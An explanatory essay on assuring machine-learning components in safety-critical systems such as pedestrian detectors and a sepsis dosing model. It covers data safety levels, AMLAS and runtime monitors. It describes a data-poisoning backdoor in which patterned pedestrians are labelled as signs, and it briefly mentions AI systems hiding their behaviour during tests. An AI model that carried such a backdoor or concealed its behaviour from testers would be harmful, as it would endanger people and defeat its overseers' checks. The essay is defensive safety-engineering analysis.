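A stricter team might call the first rating high, which would make it DSAL 4. A more relaxed team might add some images, say the error had been easy to prevent, and rate the likelihood low. That would make it DSAL 2, where the group highly recommends 3 of the 13 measures instead of 12. The lowest rating sets the level, so one optimistic answer can lower it.

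The group presents a DSAL as a judgement, not a statistical measure of likelihood, and requires teams to justify the level they choose. DO-178C does not use failure rates either, but a DSAL, unlike a DO-178C level, depends partly on the team's opinion of likelihood. It is easier to be wrong about likelihood than about consequences.

At DSAL 3 the company would have to document the gap and write a requirement to close it. The requirement has to specify variety as well as quantity: different places, clothing, amounts of rain and kinds of street lighting. If it said only that rain at night should make up 8 per cent of the images, the company would need about 8,150 more. A camera that records ten images a second could collect them in under 14 minutes, on a single wet street with the same three pedestrians, and the company would learn almost nothing about other streets. The group admits that it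 is difficult to say how much data is sufficient, and no DSAL specifies an amount.

The test images need the same attention. Suppose the company tests the detector on 20,000 images, each with one pedestrian, and again only 100 of them show rain at night. If the detector misses 40 of those 100 people and 1 per cent of the others, it finds 98.8 per cent of pedestrians overall but only 60 per cent on rainy nights. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns in its ML appendix that test data with too few rare cases gives poor insight into how a system performs in them. The company should therefore report the result for rainy nights separately.

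Even a varied, correctly labelled set does not determine what the network learns. Like the detector that relied on the pavement, the network may rely on umbrellas if most people in the rainy images carry them. This could happen even if every image were correct and the set had exactly the right share of rainy nights. A reviewer who thought of umbrellas could check for them, but there may be hundreds of such patterns that nobody thinks of.

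The group partly addresses this problem by asking teams to keep shared material out of the training and validation sets, including images from the same source or simulator, so that a shortcut learned from one set is more likely to fail in the other. It also suggests deliberately including errors and unusual cases. For assurance of the trained model, it refers readers to other sources, including *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a method for building a safety case for an ML component. The group says a full discussion of how to assure ML algorithms is beyond its scope, so the company could comply with every table and still have a detector that relies on umbrellas.

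The safest response may be to restrict the car's operational domain so that it does not drive in the rain at night. The company would lose 8 per cent of its operating hours, and the car would need a reliable way to detect rain, including rain that starts during a journey. But this restriction would not depend on what the network had learned about wet pedestrians.

### What the group asks of ML data

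In the ML appendix, the group wants the training data to cover the whole operational domain and every scenario the team must test for safety. It also wants the data to include realistic sensor faults, such as those caused by fog, ageing or a badly placed camera, and wants formal control over changes to the data. Because no finite set of images can cover every situation on the road, the group also wants a process for extending the system when it meets something new.

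Rare dangers are the hardest to cover in training data. Engineers have worked to make them rare, so recordings of ordinary driving may contain none, and staging them can be too dangerous or expensive. The group suggests simulated data but warns that the simulation may not be realistic, and that a system trained on a great many artificial emergencies may get worse at ordinary driving in good weather. It is also cautious about proving safety by driving millions of representative miles, an approach that aviation and other safety-critical fields have generally found not robust enough.

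### Bias, poisoning and omission

In the foreword to version 4.0, the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that even carefully selected ML training data can suffer from "bias, poisoning and omission". The foreword does not elaborate, but the three problems need different remedies.

Bias is a systematic distortion, such as a shortage of rainy nights in the training data. Adding more data from the same source does not remove it. None of version 4.0's mandatory objectives mentions bias by name, though a team would probably find it when checking the fidelity of its data.

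Omission means that something is missing altogether. The group's best example comes from outside ML. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, the people deciding whether to go ahead looked only at the temperatures of earlier flights on which the rubber seals had given trouble, and saw no pattern. When the flights without trouble are included, the link between cold weather and damaged seals is obvious. Version 4.0 makes it mandatory to consider how missing or hidden data could affect safety, though it is harder to work out what is missing and what effect it could have. The group mentions car park cameras that could not read some number plates because of slight flaws in the coating, which people easily ignore and the developers would have struggled to anticipate.

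Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. An attacker who can add to the training images might include pedestrians labelled as road signs, perhaps all wearing a certain pattern, so that the detector learns to ignore anyone who wears it. The detector could still pass every ordinary test, because the test images would not contain the pattern. Version 4.0 requires teams to identify and analyse any unintended behaviour that malicious data could cause. From DSAL 3 upwards, the group also highly recommends restricting who can edit the data and recording where it came from.

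These remedies work best on collections small enough to inspect. At ten seconds an image, one person could look through the company's 100,000 images in about seven working weeks, but a billion images from the web would take almost 1,400 years. For large volumes of data the group recommends statistical sampling, which is good for estimating how common a fault is but likely to miss a rare one. If an attacker had planted 100 images among the billion, a random sample of 10,000 would have about one chance in a thousand of containing any of them.

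LLMs make this problem worse, because their developers train them on vast amounts of text. In version 3.7 the Safety-Critical Systems Club blames biased training data for many "hallucinations", the false statements that LLMs present as fact, and asks for diverse, balanced and well-structured data. It also says that developers may never eliminate hallucinations completely, that relying fully on unverified output can be dangerous, and that people should evaluate how the model behaves. This advice is sensible, but it relies on checking the output because nobody can check enough of the input. The same appendix reprints two chatbots' answers about the risks of hallucination, which are weak evidence. The group plans further work on subjects including ML, LLMs and generative AI.

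How well the method works for ML remains an open question. The full worked example in version 3.7 concerns a hypothetical health-records system, in which the manufacturer's test data is rated DSAL 1 and the health organisation's incoming patient data DSAL 2. The ML appendix describes no project in which engineers applied the method to training data and then measured whether the resulting system was safer.

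## How far existing standards and safety cases can be adapted

Besides assuring the training data, engineers have to assure the component trained on it and the car or hospital that uses the component. Some would add to existing standards, some would build a safety case for each ML component, and others would use ML for less. A project can combine these approaches, and engineers at the University of York have worked on all three.

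### Adding to existing practice

London's Docklands Light Railway runs trains without drivers and has a good safety record. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show that autonomy is not new to safety engineering. The railway keeps people off its tracks and controls its traffic with signals, whereas a car on a public road must handle whatever it meets. Nobody can fully define what such a car must achieve, and it often relies on ML to perceive its surroundings. McDermid and colleagues conclude that engineers must supplement existing safety processes, but that autonomy "does not subvert" them. For example, engineers should still look for any single part whose failure could cause an accident.

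One approach divides an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and adds a separate safety analysis for each half of this cycle. Suppose a car approaches a cyclist. The analysis of sensing and understanding uses a modified form of the traditional guide-word study to find errors in the car's picture of the world, such as mistaking the cyclist for a parked bicycle. The analysis of deciding and acting assumes that this picture is perfect and looks for dangerous choices, such as overtaking with too little room. The car's brakes go through the conventional process, and all the results feed into one safety case. The advantage of this approach is that it keeps existing methods for the parts they suit.

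Padma Iyenghar, a functional safety consultant, proposes additions to ISO 26262 in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025), based on a paper written with Emil Gracic and Gregor Pawelke. ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of electronics in cars and grades functions from A to D, with D the strictest. Iyenghar finds that it has no development phases for ML, no safety properties specific to ML models, and too few methods for testing those models.

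The proposal adds phases for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. Each has defined inputs, test methods and outputs, like the standard's existing phases. A table matches properties such as robustness and uncertainty handling to test methods, most of which come from two newer international documents on AI. Manufacturers would know which tests to run, and assessors would know which results to expect.

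However, Iyenghar and colleagues chose both the properties and the source documents by expert judgement, and their proposal covers only grades A and B. They leave the higher grades, where assurance matters most, to future work.

### The six stages of AMLAS

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues build a safety case for one ML component in one system. They concentrate on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. The work has six stages, which a team repeats as it finds problems. Most of the examples in the last column are theirs:

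| Stage | What the team does | Main evidence | Example: detecting pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | Those requirements, with descriptions of the system and its surroundings | From 50 metres away, identify people on or near a crossing |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable requirements for the model | The ML requirements, and results of expert review or simulation | Locate a person to within 5 pixels, in any pose |
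| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements and their justification, three datasets, a log of decisions and the results of checks | Take images from the height of the car's own camera |
| 4. Learning | Trains several models and chooses one | The model, a development log and internal test results | Collect more sunny images if bright sunlight causes errors |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently of its developers | Verification results, and a log of the methods | Find out how much blur the model can tolerate |
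| 6. Deployment | Installs the model and tests the whole system | A log of expected errors, and integration test results | Remember a person who vanishes for a few frames |

Each stage ends with a template argument, which the team fills in with its own evidence. In the first stage, the team assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and records that assumption. As with DO-178C, a hazard that the earlier analysis missed can therefore go undetected through the whole process.

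It is hard to specify what a pedestrian is, so the second stage sets measurable requirements instead. One example in AMLAS requires the model to detect whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. That figure is illustrative, and a real team would have to justify its own. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking acceptable levels of risk from an existing system, from standards or from the people affected. A team working on a satellite that detects wildfires limited false alarms to 52 a month, the current service's average.

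In the third stage the team checks that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is rarely achievable. A road sign classifier, for example, faces 16,856 combinations of 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical datasets will have gaps, but they require the team to identify the gaps and explain why they do not matter.

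The developers never see the verification data. If they did, they could train a model to handle those particular images without fixing the weakness the images revealed. The people who collect this data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and the more critical the model, the more independent of the developers they should be. AMLAS also allows mathematical proof, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof about tiny changes to the pixels of one image is little evidence of how the model will perform in rain.

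An example from the deployment stage is less convincing. A detector that should be 80 per cent accurate cannot achieve this on every image, so the car uses the majority result from several consecutive images. If each of five images had an 80 per cent chance of being classified correctly and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time, but errors in consecutive images are rarely independent.

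### What the stages achieved in one hospital model

The best evidence that the method can change a model comes from medicine. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can harm the patient. Across 2,160 cases, the original model would have made a large change in 756 (35 per cent), while clinicians had done so in 60 (3 per cent).

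The team followed the learning stage of AMLAS. It gave the model information about relative changes in dose and added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The dose is in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no penalty for a change of up to 0.75, and beyond that the penalty increases with the size of the change. After retraining, the model recommended a large change in 170 cases, or 8 per cent.

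This restores some of the traceability that ML loses. A reviewer can trace the requirement from the danger to the patient to a term in the training formula, but still cannot find it among the model's fitted numbers. However, the penalty only discourages sudden changes, and the new model still recommended almost three times as many sudden changes as the clinicians had made. The comparison used past cases, so it does not establish that patients would have done better.

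McDermid and colleagues report that a team that included none of AMLAS's developers used it for an emergency braking system meant to protect pedestrians.

### Objectives without a fixed argument

The Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes a looser alternative through its working group on autonomous systems (SASWG). The first edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019), offered a small set of objectives that any compelling safety argument should meet. By *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V2* (2020), the group was concentrating on systems that use ML, which it thought posed the greatest assurance challenges. Parsons does not lead the group and is not among V2's 18 listed authors.

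Users can meet the objectives with any development method or form of argument. The group sometimes asks only for what is "appropriate" or "suitable", and users must justify their interpretation of those words. This makes the guidance usable in many industries but leaves a lot to the judgement of those seeking approval. The 2020 version has no equivalent of SILs, so the same objectives apply to a warehouse robot and a passenger aircraft. The group said it might add such grades later. It published version 4 in February 2024.

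McDermid and colleagues complain that frameworks like this one generally lack objective criteria for judging compliance. One of them, Philippa Ryan Conmy, had led the group that wrote this framework. They also concede that their own approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs.

### Extending the safety case to general-purpose AI

AMLAS depends on knowing what a component is for, but the developers of a large language model do not know where customers will use it. Habli and colleagues address this with an argument they call BIG, for balanced, integrated and grounded. It links an ethical argument, a safety argument for the whole system and arguments for the AI models inside it. The ethical argument covers who benefits and who bears the risk, and the system argument builds on the York guidance for autonomous systems that Parsons co-wrote. If a model has a specific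 purpose, its argument follows AMLAS.

For a general-purpose model, developers can instead argue that the model lacks the capability to cause an unacceptable outcome, or that controls reduce the risk enough. Suppose a hospital uses such a model to summarise patients' notes. The developer might show that the model gives no useful help to somebody making a biological weapon, but this would not show that its summaries reliably include details such as a penicillin allergy. The hospital needs its own argument about omissions, and about whether busy staff would notice them.

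Habli and colleagues therefore argue that safety depends on context, but accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any context. In 2025 they wrote that research on safety arguments for these models was still at an early stage, and called for case studies of real systems.

### Giving ML less to do

In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) argues that care should increase with risk. Making a picture for a presentation needs little oversight, but summarising medical investigations needs a system around the AI to catch its errors. He is most worried about generative AI in direct control, such as a model that chooses a patient's treatment or turns spoken instructions into a car's movements. He writes that such uses "could be extremely dangerous" because they would depend on a technology with almost none of the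 guarantees that safety-critical software relies on. He wants laboratory research, standards across industries and specialised safety analyses to come first, and thinks it should take a long time to reach such uses.

Alexander is also cautious about using generative AI for safety work. Parsons had expected AI might help by writing safety cases, but Alexander thinks the value of a hazard list or safety case lies mainly in what engineers learn by making it, and nobody can tell from the finished document what they learned. A team might generate a hazard list that looks complete to them without learning anything about their system.

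The consultancy Adelard reached a related conclusion in its 2026 study for the Office for Nuclear Regulation. It recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, and expects its approach to work where the system can tolerate uncertainty about the AI's reliability. To assure a model that keeps learning in service, engineers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. This objection doesn't apply to models that stop learning before they enter service, and Adelard sees great potential for AI in nuclear work, from predicting maintenance to robots that clean up old sites.

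A common way to limit an ML component is to put a simpler monitor between it and the machinery. Habli and colleagues describe an AI component that keeps a drone stable and a monitor that blocks unexpectedly large changes of direction. Engineers can specify and test the monitor by traditional methods, and the AI component then needs less assurance. In the same newsletter issue as Iyenghar, Nick Tudor also favours safety monitoring on board drones, because the radio link to a ground controller will fail at some point.

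Monitors work best when a simple rule can recognise a dangerous output. A few lines of ordinary code could stop the sepsis model from changing a dose by more than 0.75, although clinicians made larger changes in 60 cases, perhaps sometimes with good reason. No such rule can tell whether a camera image contains a pedestrian the detector has missed. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that while an image classifier is running, the system usually has no correct answer to compare its output with.

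In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) shows that the component's place in the system also matters. He examines TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, which describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it. Ladkin compares such a model to an oracle. Engineers have to know which queries the system will send it and whether it answers them accurately, which is a smaller task than assuring every answer it might give.

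But not all ML works like this. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls, so that the pilot could fly normally even if some control surfaces stopped working. The network sends its output to the controls without being queried. Ladkin argues that the description in TR 5469 does not fit such a system, and that any safety function would have to sit between the network and the controls.

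Ladkin says the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software. He wants engineers both to contain such software and to learn more from its structure and training, but he does not argue for a general restriction on ML. In a post that Spriggs (2024) quotes in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety*, he expects the constraints on AI in safety-related systems to come from technical standards, perhaps backed by law. A specification with actual requirements was then in preparation to follow TR 5469.

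### Do the old methods fail, or do they need additions?

An engineer could accept what both Parsons and McDermid have written about adapting existing methods, although they seem to disagree. In February 2024 Parsons, criticising techniques of analysis, wrote that engineers had no established tools for analysing the new systems. Two months later McDermid and colleagues wrote that autonomy did not subvert existing processes, but they were mainly defending principles, and they said that the methods needed to be "complemented or revised". Engineers should still look for hazards, but they will not find all of them with the old guide words.

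Parsons's joint work is also less pessimistic about existing safety tools than his prefaces, and closer to McDermid's position. Their 2023 paper describes how an organisation should change its safety management system rather than abandon it. Parsons also reviewed a draft of AMLAS and later co-wrote York's guidance on autonomous systems, which supplements traditional safety work.

Parsons complains that systems are too complex, with too many parts and interactions, as well as opaque. AMLAS covers one component and the York guidance covers one autonomous system, so they are less helpful when several machines create a danger together even though each works to specification.

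The evidence so far only weakly favours additions. The sepsis and wildfire projects show that engineers can carry out the extended methods and that the results can improve a model, but not that the methods find nearly all the serious hazards. To show that, engineers would need a long record of systems in service, including any accidents the analysis failed to predict.

### Can a good argument make up for missing evidence?

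Because nobody can test for very low failure rates, traditional standards rely on evidence about the development process. AMLAS also produces process evidence, including logs of decisions, independent checks and data that the developers never saw, but nobody knows how much confidence this evidence deserves. AMLAS dates only from 2021, whereas aviation has decades of experience with DO-178C and its predecessors.

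In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) support structured assurance cases but are concerned that methods for assuring AI lack theories that would justify confidence in its behaviour. They also stress that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and that everyday techniques do not scale up to that level. A template can make a team state why 93 per cent accuracy is enough for a pedestrian detector, but it cannot supply a good reason if there is none.

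The record of safety cases in conventional engineering is also inconclusive. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but report critics' objection that there is little robust evidence that they are an effective way of regulating. They add that people adopt the approach because it seems sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that it works. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 found that a safety case can also become a paper exercise.

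The strongest reply is that an explicit argument makes missing evidence easier to see. A regulator who reads that a detector is safe "because it passed 20,000 tests" can ask how many of those tests included rain at night. This is a good reason to require an argument, but it also means that an honestly written safety case for an ML component may show that nobody should approve the component for the proposed use.

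### Where assuring the data fits

The Data Safety Guidance fits most easily into the third stage of AMLAS. Its 23 data properties are more detailed than the four that Hawkins and colleagues use, and include some, such as traceability, that a team might otherwise overlook. A team can also use its assurance levels to decide how much rigour the data needs. AMLAS adds links from the data to a system hazard and to a tested model, which the Data Safety Guidance largely does not cover.

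The two methods also overlap, since both involve setting data requirements, recording decisions and checking for gaps. A team that applied them separately could do much of the work twice and might reach different conclusions about the same images. It would do better to use the guide words to find problems with the data and then record the results in the AMLAS argument.

Hawkins and colleagues say that data can make it possible for a model to meet its safety requirements but cannot guarantee this on its own.

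Data assurance competes more directly with restricting ML, because both cost money. A company short of rainy-night images might have to choose between collecting more and building a reliable rain detector. But a company that restricts ML still has to look after its data. For example, a monitor that limits changes in a drug dose relies on a number that somebody could enter as 7.5 instead of 0.75.
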